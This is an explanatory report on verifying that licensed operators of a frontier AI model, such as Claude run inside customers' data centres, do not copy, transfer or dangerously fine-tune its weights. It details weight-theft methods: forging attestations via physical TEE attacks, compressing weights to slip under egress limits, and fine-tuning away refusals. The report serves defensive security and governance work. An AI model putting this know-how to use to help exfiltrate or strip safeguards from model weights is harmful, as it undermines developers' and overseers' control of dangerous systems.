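# Monitoring Licensed Operators of a Frontier AI Model: What It Would Take to Verify No Copying, Transfer or Dangerous Fine-Tuning

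## Who runs a model it does not own, and what the licence forbids

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Training one costs developers very large sums and produces a computer file. Makers of the best-known closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, guard that file and sell access to the model's answers. A developer can also let another organisation run the model under a licence that forbids copying the file, passing it on, or training the model further in ways that restore dangerous abilities. Monitoring a licensed operator means checking whether it follows those terms. Software firms have long audited their licensees, and arms inspectors have counted warheads, but monitoring an AI operator is a somewhat different task because the operator needs constant access to the file it must not copy or pass on.

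The licensor owns the model and sets the terms of the licence. The operator runs the model at a licensed site, a data centre where the terms allow it to hold the model file. The verifier checks that the operator complies, and may be the licensor itself, a hired auditor, a regulator or, under an agreement between two governments, a foreign inspector.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which contain what the model has learned. The program that uses them is short by comparison, and competent engineers elsewhere could write their own version. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in many successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This process,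 called inference, reads the weights but does not change them.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A program runs the finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, measures how far its answers are from the wanted ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, repeating this many times. Companies do this for harmless purposes, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of insurance claims. But a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon also comes from training and is stored in the same weights, so further training can undo it. The same chips can be used for harmless or dangerous fine-tuning, and a visitor cannot tell which is happening by looking at them.

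Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer, though an encrypted copy is usable only with access to its key. A developer that sells answers over the internet can end a customer's access immediately by cancelling the account, but it cannot recall a copied file or switch it off. It can still sue, or release a better model that makes the stolen one less valuable. Copying also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it as it would a missing canister of uranium. Watching a thief delete the file doesn't show that he has no other copies.

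### Arrangements that already exist

Cloud companies have hosted closed models for some years. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the systems that run inference for Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. On a second product, which customers also buy through an AWS account, Anthropic operates those systems and AWS handles login, permissions and billing. Two customers who both get Claude through AWS may therefore be sending their text to weights run by different companies. Bedrock has also added OpenAI's models, at first in what AWS called a limited preview. In each case the customer sends text and receives text back, with no access to the hardware.

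That distance shrank on 2 December 2026, when AWS and Anthropic announced that Claude would run in AI Factories, a service in which AWS installs its own equipment in a customer's data centre. Until then, Claude had run only on Anthropic's own servers or those of cloud providers, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). AWS (2025) had launched the service a year earlier, and Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers' existing infrastructure* (2025) presented it as a help to companies and public bodies with rules about where their data may sit. OpenAI's models are also becoming available in AI Factories, though availability will vary by geography, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

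The customer supplies the building, the electricity and the cooling. AWS supplies the chips, the network, the storage and the software, and normally needs three to six months to set them up once the data hall is ready. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers provide "the physical data center hardware", but according to AWS's own account and most of the coverage, they provide only the space and the power. The difference matters because a customer that took delivery of the servers could open them before anyone else saw them.

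AWS also lets only its own personnel operate the infrastructure, according to an AI Factories FAQ that predates the Claude offer. AWS and the model makers choose the models, and AWS clears closed models with the companies that own them. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, new versions arrive when they reach AWS's public regions, and the vendors decide which country gets which model. The customer decides who may use the site. It can admit a "trusted community" of other organisations, and it can agree with AWS on the nationality or security clearance of the local staff. The site keeps a connection to an AWS region, through which customers manage their work on the site. Cornelißen found no description, from AWS or Anthropic, of a site that runs without any outside connection.

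Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos* stresses that the customer does not download the model. The offer splits the operator's role between AWS, which administers the machines, and the customer, which controls the building, its power supply and physical access.

Almost nothing is public about custody of the weights. Cornelißen looked for a statement of who owns the weights at the customer's site and found none, nor any suggestion that the customer owns them or could take them away. The published assurances are about the customer's data instead. AWS says a hardware security system called Nitro v7 prevents both AWS and Anthropic from seeing that data. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its own environments, which suggests that the system also keeps the customer away from the weights. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude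 d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reports that Amazon also says it meets Anthropic's security requirements.

All of these assurances come from the seller, and Cornelißen found no independent check of the claim that nobody has access. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*, a guide for IT departments, advises buyers to ask how AWS audits that claim, which AWS staff can enter the building or reach the system remotely, and what happens to the hardware if the customer leaves. A licensor would want the same answers about its weights, and Anthropic may well have them in a contract that outsiders cannot read.

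It is not clear that such a site is running yet. Wheatley writes that the Turkish bank Akbank is using Claude on its premises, but KBY Technologies quotes AWS as saying that Akbank and two Brazilian companies are "looking to bring Claude on-premises".

### Three claims to check

Suppose a licence of this kind is in force and a verifier wants to know whether the operator has kept it. The verifier has three claims to check:

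1. No copy of the weights has left the site.
2. The operator has not passed the weights to anyone else.
3. No forbidden fine-tuning has taken place.

The claim about copies and the claim about transfer overlap, but one can be false while the other is true. A hacker can steal a copy without the operator transferring anything. An operator can also transfer the weights without any data leaving the building, by giving another firm's engineers a login to the machines or by selling that firm the data centre. The contract determines who counts as "anyone else", since an AI Factory can lawfully serve several organisations at once.

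Fine-tuning raises a different difficulty, because a licence may allow some of it. AWS describes AI Factories as infrastructure for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, and customers there can rent ordinary computing capacity alongside the closed models. Chips and software suitable for fine-tuning are therefore in the same building as the weights, although this does not mean that customers can fine-tune Claude. Finding training under way is not enough to establish a breach.

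An operator's compliance means that it did not copy the model, transfer it or fine-tune it dangerously, and there is no direct evidence of something that did not happen. A verifier can at most list the ways a breach could occur, block or monitor each one, and state a level of confidence, which is limited by how complete the list is.

The claims also depend on one another, and mostly on the claim that no copy has left the site. If an operator fine-tunes the model on site in a forbidden way, it can still end the harm by deleting the altered weights, provided that nothing got out in the meantime. Once a readable copy has left, inspecting the site cannot show whether anyone is fine-tuning that copy, because the training may be happening in another country.

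### Preventing, detecting in time, proving afterwards

A verifier can use a device or an inspection for three different purposes, and people who argue about verification often assume a tool serves a purpose it does not.

Prevention makes a breach impossible, or so slow and costly that it is not worth attempting. An egress limit, which caps the amount of data that may leave the building, works this way if it holds, even if no one notices the attempt.

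Detecting a breach in time means raising an alarm while somebody can still act on it. The time available depends on the breach. For copying, the deadline is when the thief has enough of the file to rebuild a working model, which could be minutes after the transfer begins on a fast connection. For on-site fine-tuning, it is when someone first uses the altered model or moves it elsewhere. Monthly inspections might be frequent enough to catch a long training run but too infrequent to stop a copy that takes an afternoon.

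If a model turns up on a stranger's server carrying a fingerprint, a hidden mark that the licensor put into one particular licensee's copy, the licensor has grounds for a lawsuit or a penalty. Neither recovers the model, but the prospect of being found out may deter the next operator. The evidence has to meet a higher standard than an alarm does. A guard can stop a shipment on suspicion because a mistaken stop can be put right later. A court or a foreign government will want evidence that it can examine for itself, and will ask whether the copy might have leaked from the licensor's own offices.

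### Three kinds of operator

How much any check is worth depends on who might be breaking the terms.

The *honest but careless* operator intends to comply with the licence but makes mistakes. It leaves a server unpatched, or a technician makes a backup and forgets about it. Its records are truthful but may be incomplete, and it will install what the verifier asks for. If the model is stolen, someone other than the operator stole it.

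An *honest operator with a dishonest insider* has an employee with valid credentials who takes the weights for money, out of conviction or under threat. Management still wants to catch this person, so a rule that two people must approve every access remains largely effective. But the verifier can no longer accept a log that the insider could edit. In an AI Factory, the insider could work for AWS or the customer, whose staff share a physical space, as KBY Technologies points out.

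In a *dishonest organisation or state*, management itself wants the copy, and it controls the doors, the cables, the records and the people who answer the inspector's questions. It also knows when the inspector is coming. A state can order an honest company to cheat and then shield it from the courts. Against such an operator, the verifier can rely only on things the operator cannot fake, such as equipment the verifier sealed itself or a cryptographic key the operator never holds. Cameras and access logs that work well against a careless firm may be useless as evidence if the firm's directors are involved in the theft.

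*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, sets out the usual scale for rating a site's security against thieves. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a system can probably withstand.

| Level | Attack that the system can probably withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
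| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly states | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

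RAND's scale suits the careless operator well, and from SL3 it also covers insiders. It suits the third kind of operator, one that steals the weights itself, badly. RAND assumed an organisation that wants to protect its weights from outsiders and the occasional disloyal employee, but this operator already has access to them. A site could meet SL5 against every foreign intelligence service and still give the licensor no protection from the people who run it, unless the defences also restrict those people.

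### An example site

To compare methods of checking, this report uses an example of a licensed site with 1,000 AI chips, a model whose weights fill 1 TB (1,000 GB), and 1,000 GB of ordinary output traffic a day. The figures are round and invented. A model of that size has a trillion weights at one byte each, or half a trillion at two bytes each, and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The traffic averages nearly 12 MB a second, about the capacity of a decent household fibre line. This is a generous figure for a site that sends out only text. At roughly four bytes per token, 1,000 GB is 250 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2,900 tokens per second from every chip. A real text service of this size might well send less, which would leave a thief less legitimate traffic in which to hide a copy. Sending images, documents and program files as well would raise the figure.

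On these numbers, the whole model is exactly as large as one day of legitimate output. The chips supply 24,000 chip-hours a day, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. If an operator diverted one per cent of that time to its own training, it would have 240 chip-hours a day, and ordinary downtime could easily hide the diversion.

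## Weights that decrypt only on approved hardware

An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without its key, so the licensor of the example site could send the encrypted 1 TB file over an ordinary connection and keep the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, rules out computing directly on encrypted weights because the known methods are too immature for models of this size. The weights must therefore exist in readable form somewhere in the operator's building while the model runs.

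A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed to hide code and data from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts the environment's memory, stops the operating system from reading it, and disables the debugging tools engineers use to look inside a running program. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware it is and which software it has loaded. The licensor checks the attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and so relies on the chip maker's signature instead of the operator's word.

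### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the sequence for a closed model on machines that somebody other than the model's owner runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose much the same one. With the details from both, it goes like this:

1. The licensor packs the program that runs the model, with a minimal operating system, into a single file called an image, and signs it. It encrypts the weights and writes a policy that states when the key may go out.
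2. The operator sets up the server, switches the accelerators (the AI chips) into their protected mode, and starts the image inside a trusted execution environment.
3. A verification service sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The machine collects a measurement of the loaded software. This is a short string computed from the software's contents, and changing a single byte of the software changes the string. The processor and the accelerator each sign evidence about their own state, tied to the nonce.
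5. The verification service checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, that the measurements match the approved values, and that the nonce is fresh.
6. If everything matches, a key broker, the service that holds the decryption key, encrypts that key so that only this running environment can open it. The environment created a temporary pair of keys for the purpose and put the public one in its signed statement.
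7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering requests.

The nonce stops the operator from recording an honest machine's attestation and replaying it later from a machine it has tampered with. The temporary keys make any copied traffic between broker and server unusable. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also requires the system to "fail closed", which means that any mismatch, such as unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or an accelerator in an unapproved state, ends the exchange without releasing a key.

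### What a matching measurement establishes

A match shows that the machine loaded the software version the licensor approved, but someone has to read the code to find out whether that version is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code, because the customer has a similar worry about its own data. The compiled program could still differ from the audited source, and if one party alone controls the build, the others have to trust that it added nothing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and compares the results.

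The design could also help enforce the ban on dangerous fine-tuning. Suppose the image can load weights and produce text but contains no code to adjust the weights, save them or load replacements. As long as the protection holds, the operator cannot fine-tune the model inside the environment or open the weights anywhere else, so nobody would need to watch the chips for signs of training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic restrict their paper to inference, so this use goes beyond what they claim. Enforcement is harder if the licence permits some fine-tuning, because the licensor must then approve an image that contains training code, and the measurement alone would not show what the operator trained the model to do.

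The accelerators complicate matters because the weights have to travel between them and the main processor. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have a protected mode in which they can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally and sign evidence about their own state. Other designs attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's protected environment and send it the weights unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say "is not airtight".

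They also treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of scope. A frontier model normally runs on several accelerators at once, which pass intermediate results to one another over fast links. The licensor of a 1 TB model would need separate assurance that those links are secure.

### Who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three ways to manage the decryption key. A cloud host's own key service is the easiest to set up, but the host could technically use it to decrypt the weights, and so could a thief who took over the licensor's administrator account and edited the release policy. The licensor can instead run the key service on its own machine, but it must then build the service securely, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network. The third option is to generate and keep the key inside the trusted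 execution environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on weight security as effectively requiring this option for SL4 and SL5.

Where the key service should run depends on whom the licensor distrusts. The paper warns that the assurance fails whenever a party other than the model's owner controls the key service and only software rules protect it. Yet in NVIDIA's guide, the model provider loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. This lets the customer keep working when its outside connection fails, but a dishonest customer would have the machine that holds the keys in its own building.

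Keeping the key inside the protected environment guards it against the cloud host but makes it harder for the licensor to withdraw. A licensor that runs its own broker elsewhere can stop answering requests for the key. If the environment at the site already has everything it needs to decrypt the weights, the licensor has to rely on the approved software to stop when instructed.

### Counting copies and withdrawing keys

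The broker logs every key release. NVIDIA requires such a log and requires that it contain no prompts, answers, weights or keys, so a licensor could show it to an auditor or a foreign inspector without revealing any of these.

If eight chips together hold one working copy of the model, the example site's 1,000 chips can hold 125 copies at a time. If every group of chips restarts once a day, the broker should log 125 releases a day, each with the image and the chips involved. A request from an unknown chip would stand out, as would an extra release without a matching restart. A server that crashes and reloads adds an entry without adding a copy, so to keep the count of copies accurate, the broker has to close the old entry when the same chips make another request.

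The count covers only the copies the licensor authorised. If someone reads the weights out of a server's memory after a proper release, the log still shows one copy. An insider who could edit the log could also hide a release, so the verifier needs to keep the log, or a copy of it, outside the operator's reach.

Withdrawing permission stops further key releases, but a server that already has its key can keep running the model. The licensor can limit this by writing an expiry into the approved program, which might require renewal every 24 hours and erase the weights and the key if none arrives. A dishonest operator could then run the model for at most a day after withdrawal, if the program gets the time from a source the operator cannot alter. A shorter interval reduces that time but makes the service more vulnerable to network faults. With hourly renewal, a two-hour fault could shut down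 a bank's customer support.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server has to load the weights. They warn that when the licensor replaces a flawed image, it must remove the old image's permission to receive keys. Otherwise an attacker can start the old image, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw once the key arrives.

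Encrypted weights still need careful protection. The paper allows them to sit in less secure storage, but it also describes thieves who steal them now and wait for a way to decrypt them. A thief who already has the encrypted 1 TB file only needs to get the 32-byte key out of the site, and a limit on outgoing data designed to stop a 1 TB transfer would not stop the key from leaving. Changing the key later does not help, because the stolen file still opens with the old key.

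### A standard for releasing keys to customers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper is a reference design and lists no products that follow it. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (using trusted execution environments to protect data while a computer works on it), published an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a model's builder signs the conditions under which its weights may be decrypted, and a broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change. Imran Siddique, an executive at OPAQUE, told Pogorelec that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas this one "protects the model from the customer".

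OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Reproducible builds depend on this kind of comparison. Both claims come from the company itself. The AMD and Intel servers were also in data centres run by large cloud firms, so a licensor can learn little from those runs about a server that a hostile customer can open.

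The public version shows less because, as Pogorelec explains, its demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process on one computer, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite has 91 checks at four levels, but they all use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the accelerator. Passing all 91 shows a developer that the logic works as written, but the licensor has to run a separate test on a particular server to find out whether it protects a particular model.

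The standard is a developer preview and relies on the chips for security, so for now it is mainly useful as a common format. A licensor, a chip maker and a regulator could use it to agree on a list of conditions and read the same record of releases.

### AWS Nitro v7 and "zero operator access"

AWS uses Nitro, a combination of hardware and software, to separate customers from one another and from its own staff. AWS says Nitro version 7, the basis of its offer to run Claude in customers' buildings, provides "zero operator access". By "operator" AWS means its own technicians, while this report uses the word for the licensed organisation.

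Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports that the claim covers both AWS's own Trainium accelerators and Nvidia's, and that Bedrock applies the same policy during inference. The stated purpose, both there and in Wheatley's account, is to protect customer data. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes the offer as "keeping sensitive AI workloads under their control", where "their" refers to the customers. This wording reassures a customer such as a bank, but it doesn't specify what the customer cannot control, which is the information a licensor wants.

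The barrier probably protects the weights from AWS staff. During inference, the weights and the customer's text are both in the accelerator's memory, so a technician who cannot read one should have no easy way to read the other. Customers who use the model through Bedrock cannot reach that memory over the network either. But a promise that AWS technicians cannot log in does not cover a customer who opens the server. The published claim is about customer data and does not guarantee that the weights are safe from the owner of the building.

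In 2023 the security firm NCC Group published a report on Nitro's interfaces and security claims, including an earlier form of this one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the report and note that people outside a cloud company find such restrictions hard to verify. They add that AWS's service terms include the guarantee, so a breach would have legal consequences. The report predates v7 and the move of Claude into customers' buildings, so it covers neither.

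AWS has also published a claim based on formal verification about the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that keeps customers' workloads apart on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors. Formal verification is a method of proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification says in every case. AWS did this work itself, and it covers general-purpose processors rather than the accelerators that hold a model's weights. A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as expected, and a person with physical access may be able to change how it behaves.

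### Weights locked to particular chips

In the designs above, a broker controls whether a machine gets the key each time it starts. Some researchers would instead tie the weights to the chips themselves. Each chip could hold a secret that never leaves it, and the licensor could encrypt the model's key so that only that chip could decrypt it. Weights copied to another data centre would then be unreadable there, even if it had identical chips and software.

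In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include "model locking" among hardware controls meant to support an international pause on very large training runs. They also list offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid permit, which can be delivered without a network connection. A licensor could use this to enforce an expiry date at a site that refuses any outside connection. They took most of their list from earlier work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they acknowledge that some of the measures, especially those that require changes to hardware, are not ready for use.

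In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose a more commercial version that uses trusted execution environments to bind a licence to a device, so that the licensed weights cannot move to another one. They believe the idea is new. The proposal is for personal computers and office workstations, and its main example is a 70-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the model at the example site. Vinjam has patent applications pending on several parts of the design, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

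Locking would make copies easier to count. If the licensor prepares keys for 1,000 named chips, it knows in advance where the model can run and doesn't need to reconstruct that from a log. But locking would make maintenance harder. When one of the eight chips that share a copy fails, the licensor must authorise a replacement and confirm that the old chip is out of use. Spare chips would need keys in advance or a quick way to get them. Locking also depends on each chip's secret key staying secret, so it has the same weakness as attestation when the operator attacks the hardware.

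### When the operator can open the server

Attestation produces a report of what a chip loaded, and that report is only as trustworthy as the chip's signing key. Pogorelec notes that under OPAQUE's standard, a verifier cannot tell from a valid signature whether the key is authorised or one that an attacker has already extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges that physical attacks on these chips exist and refers readers to the research.

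Two physical attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used cheap equipment. Battering RAM, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, defeated protected environments on Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory, using about $50 of equipment. TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix, attacked servers with the newer DDR5 memory for less than $1,000. It extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations and used them to forge statements that passed verification. It also showed that the forgeries could undermine attestation for Nvidia's protected accelerators. Intel and AMD responded that they did not design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind.

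These prices leave out the scarce expertise an attack requires, and the attacker also needs time alone with the server. Neither is much of an obstacle to a state that hosts the data centre. Such an operator could use a forged attestation to get the licensor's broker to send the key to an unprotected machine, and the log would record an authorised copy on an approved chip. The licensor could revoke the chip's certificate once it learned of the forgery, but the operator might already have the decrypted weights, and revocation would not recover them.

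The industry's goal is modest. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a trade body quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make reading protected data while a program runs "not an economically or logically viable attack". That standard is sensible for one customer's payroll records, but a frontier model costs so much to train that an attack far more expensive than these would still be worthwhile.

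At RAND's upper security levels, SL4 and SL5, a trusted execution environment must include protection against physical attacks, and auditors must check and sign the code that runs inside it, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary. A chip whose maker excludes such attacks from its security claims cannot meet the first condition alone. Someone must add physical protection, such as locked and sealed enclosures that record any opening, and control the servers from the factory onwards. The paper also warns that attestation may not reveal hardware altered before it reaches the data centre.

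Attested key release is still a strong defence against careless operators and remote hackers. A forgotten backup contains only encrypted weights, and a stolen password does not open the protected memory. The scheme also obstructs a dishonest employee, who would need hours of undisturbed work on a server, not just a login. A cheating organisation can arrange those hours, and the licensor's confidence then depends mostly on who monitors the server room.

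### The dispute over insiders at cloud hosts

In November 2025, critics of Anthropic argued that the company already faced this problem at its cloud hosts and was not meeting the standard for protecting model weights in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety commitments. They said that a senior Amazon executive who wanted a copy of Claude could get to a server running the model and read out the weights, because ordinary cloud data centres are not built to protect against the people in charge of them. They cited the confidential inference paper as evidence that Anthropic knew what its hosts still lacked.

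A defender of the company replied that cloud customers have always had to manage hosts they do not fully trust, and do so with many overlapping controls. The weights would be inside locked-down environments that receive keys only when needed, in buildings with their own defences against disloyal staff. The same cloud firms hold top-secret data for the American government. The defender argued that the critics had to name a specific control that would fail, and had not done so.

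The critics answered that the classified data centres are separate facilities and that, as far as they knew, Claude ran in ordinary ones. One of them offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would side with him. He said he was objecting to a broken commitment, not judging whether Anthropic's defences were reasonable in themselves. Whether Anthropic broke the commitment depends partly on the policy's wording. Under version 2.2, adopted in May 2025, the standard that then applied to Anthropic's strongest models did not cover sophisticated insiders, and readers can disagree about whether an executive at a hosting company counts as such an insider or as an outside corporate thief.

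The physical attacks published that autumn strengthen the critics' technical point by showing that a protected environment can fail when someone has physical access to the server. It is still unclear whether an Amazon executive could arrange such access unnoticed, because that depends on door records, staffing rules and Anthropic's private terms with its hosts, which neither side had seen. Claude is now offered inside customers' own buildings, where the same question applies to the customer's directors, who decide who may enter the data hall.

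## Limiting what can leave the site

A thief who has read the weights out of a server's memory still has to get them out of the building. The example site's model fills 1 TB, so an egress limit, which caps outgoing data, can make it slow to send. This works however the thief got hold of the weights.

### How long a theft takes

The time needed to move a model out is

T = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and r is the rate at which data can leave unnoticed. At the example site, S is 1,000 GB. A thief who could use all of the ordinary output traffic, 1,000 GB a day, would need one day. If checks on the outputs left room to hide only 5 GB a day, the theft would take 200 days. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut that to 20 days.

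A thief can compress weights further than a developer would, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*) shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold, and after repair it lost only 1.6 percentage points on a knowledge test. A model of 7 billion weights lost much more. They also suggest 160-fold compression for a model of 70 billion weights, but they report no test of the rebuilt model. Sixteenfold compression would cut T from 200 days to 12.5. That assumes the weights start at two bytes each. If the example model already uses one byte per weight, the saving is about eightfold and T is 25 days.

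The licensor can do little to limit how much a thief can compress the model (c). When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed file was only 3 to 10 per cent larger, which would add about a day to the 12.5-day transfer.

Slowing a theft down helps only if somebody is likely to notice it while it is going on. Brown and colleagues give the thief's chance of finishing as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 0.1 per cent, as they assume, a 200-day theft succeeds 82 per cent of the time and a 20-day theft 98 per cent. If p is 1 per cent, those chances fall to 13 and 82 per cent. The formula holds p constant however much the thief sends. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a thief who sends more each day should be easier to spot. At a licensed site, p also depends on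 who receives the alarms. If the operator's own managers are the thieves and nobody else is watching, p is close to zero and they can take the full 200 days with little risk of being caught.

### From upload limits to Anthropic's egress controls

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He hoped the limits could do more than delay theft. If everything a model wrote during its working life took up less space than its weights, a developer could cap total uploads below the size of the weights, and no one could ever copy out the full weights over the network.

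Greenblatt argued that a developer expecting its best model to write far more text than it had read in training would usually do better to spend the money on a stronger model. By a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens per weight, so the number of tokens a model writes might be roughly comparable to the number of its weights. As an extreme case, he imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would fill 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights.

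The estimate of a tenth of a bit per token was optimistic. In a small experiment Fabien Roger ran for the post, outputs compressed to less than one bit per token, but a tenth looked unlikely without further measures. At a full bit per token, the books would fill 100 TB and the advantage would be gone. Greenblatt, who said he was no security expert, saw about a 25 per cent chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60 per cent chance of the weaker claim that limiting uploads is a useful line of defence.

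Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures it describes. Setting the limits had forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect intruders. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

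In describing its egress limit, Anthropic does not give a figure for the cap or say who may raise it. Anthropic requires outside companies that host its models to match a list of controls, including audit logs, access approval and protection against insiders. The list omits an egress limit, although it may be incomplete. A licensor that relied on such a list would have to add the limit to the licence.

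The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, published a more detailed specification in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts every machine with direct access to the weights inside a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft even if the other defences fail, and data too large to send under that limit must travel on encrypted drives. The draft's acknowledgements list security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the draft describes a target, and their help does not mean that either company has built such an enclave.

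### Why customers' traffic keeps the cap high

An operator cannot set the cap below what its customers need to receive. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimate that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. Both figures are rough, and the first is partly a guess scaled up from another company's traffic. A reader separately estimated 1 to 10 TB for each, counting the text per data centre, and noted that Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report. On either estimate, a cap just high enough for the customers' text delays a thief by about a day.

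The example site has the same problem. A cap of 5 GB a day would block 99.5 per cent of its output. Even a cap of 1,000 GB a day, enforced as a constant speed, would be too low during busy hours. If the operator doubled the permitted speed to handle those hours, a thief using all of it could take the model in half a day. A daily quota would handle busy hours better, because it would let traffic surge without raising the day's total.

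A thief who used all of the site's outgoing bandwidth would leave customers without answers. One reader told Rinberg and colleagues that somebody would surely notice, and they agreed. But a thief who can finish before anyone responds may not care. If the operator is the thief, customers would also complain to the operator, which could blame an outage.

The amount of data that leaves the site depends heavily on the kind of output. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives about 30 KB of text a day, but that one image a day raises this to 1.5 MB, and half an hour of video to more than 1 GB. They suggest generating pictures and sound on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text. A licence could require this, though it would take some redesign.

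Compressing the text allows a tighter cap. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each next token. The machines inside send only what the weaker model failed to predict, and the machines outside reconstruct the full answer. Discarded drafts and intermediate reasoning need not leave the site. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations and compressed the text to 18 per cent of its size, or about 10 per cent with small add-ons that adapted the weaker model to each topic. At the example site, a tenfold reduction would allow a cap of 100 GB a day and raise T from one day to ten, though a thief who compressed the weights tenfold would reduce T to one day again.

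Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more radical method. A small model outside the site drafts an answer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the site. On harder test questions, this closed between 7 and 38 per cent of the performance gap between the two models. A bank's customers would not accept this in place of the model they were paying for. The researchers say the method is not ready for use.

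### Where the limit sits and who can raise it

The cheapest limit is a setting in the site's router, but the operator's own administrator can change it in a minute. Greenblatt wants the physical connection to be incapable of carrying more than the limit. A 100-megabit-per-second network port, for instance, passes at most 1,080 GB a day whatever the software does. He would also split the light in the fibre and send it to several independent traffic meters, some built from differently manufactured parts. The meters would have no internet connection, only a screen for staff to read. These measures protect the weights only if data has no other way out, so the verifier also has to find the line for the building's alarm system and the network that technicians use for repairs.

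A meter that counts bytes can miss information hidden in the timing of messages, little-used parts of their headers, or slight variations in the light signal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway device to erase these hidden signals. Its design uses passive fibre splitters and random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. This would suit a licensor and an operator who distrust each other, but when the paper was written, the demonstration device was still only a plan with a cost estimate.

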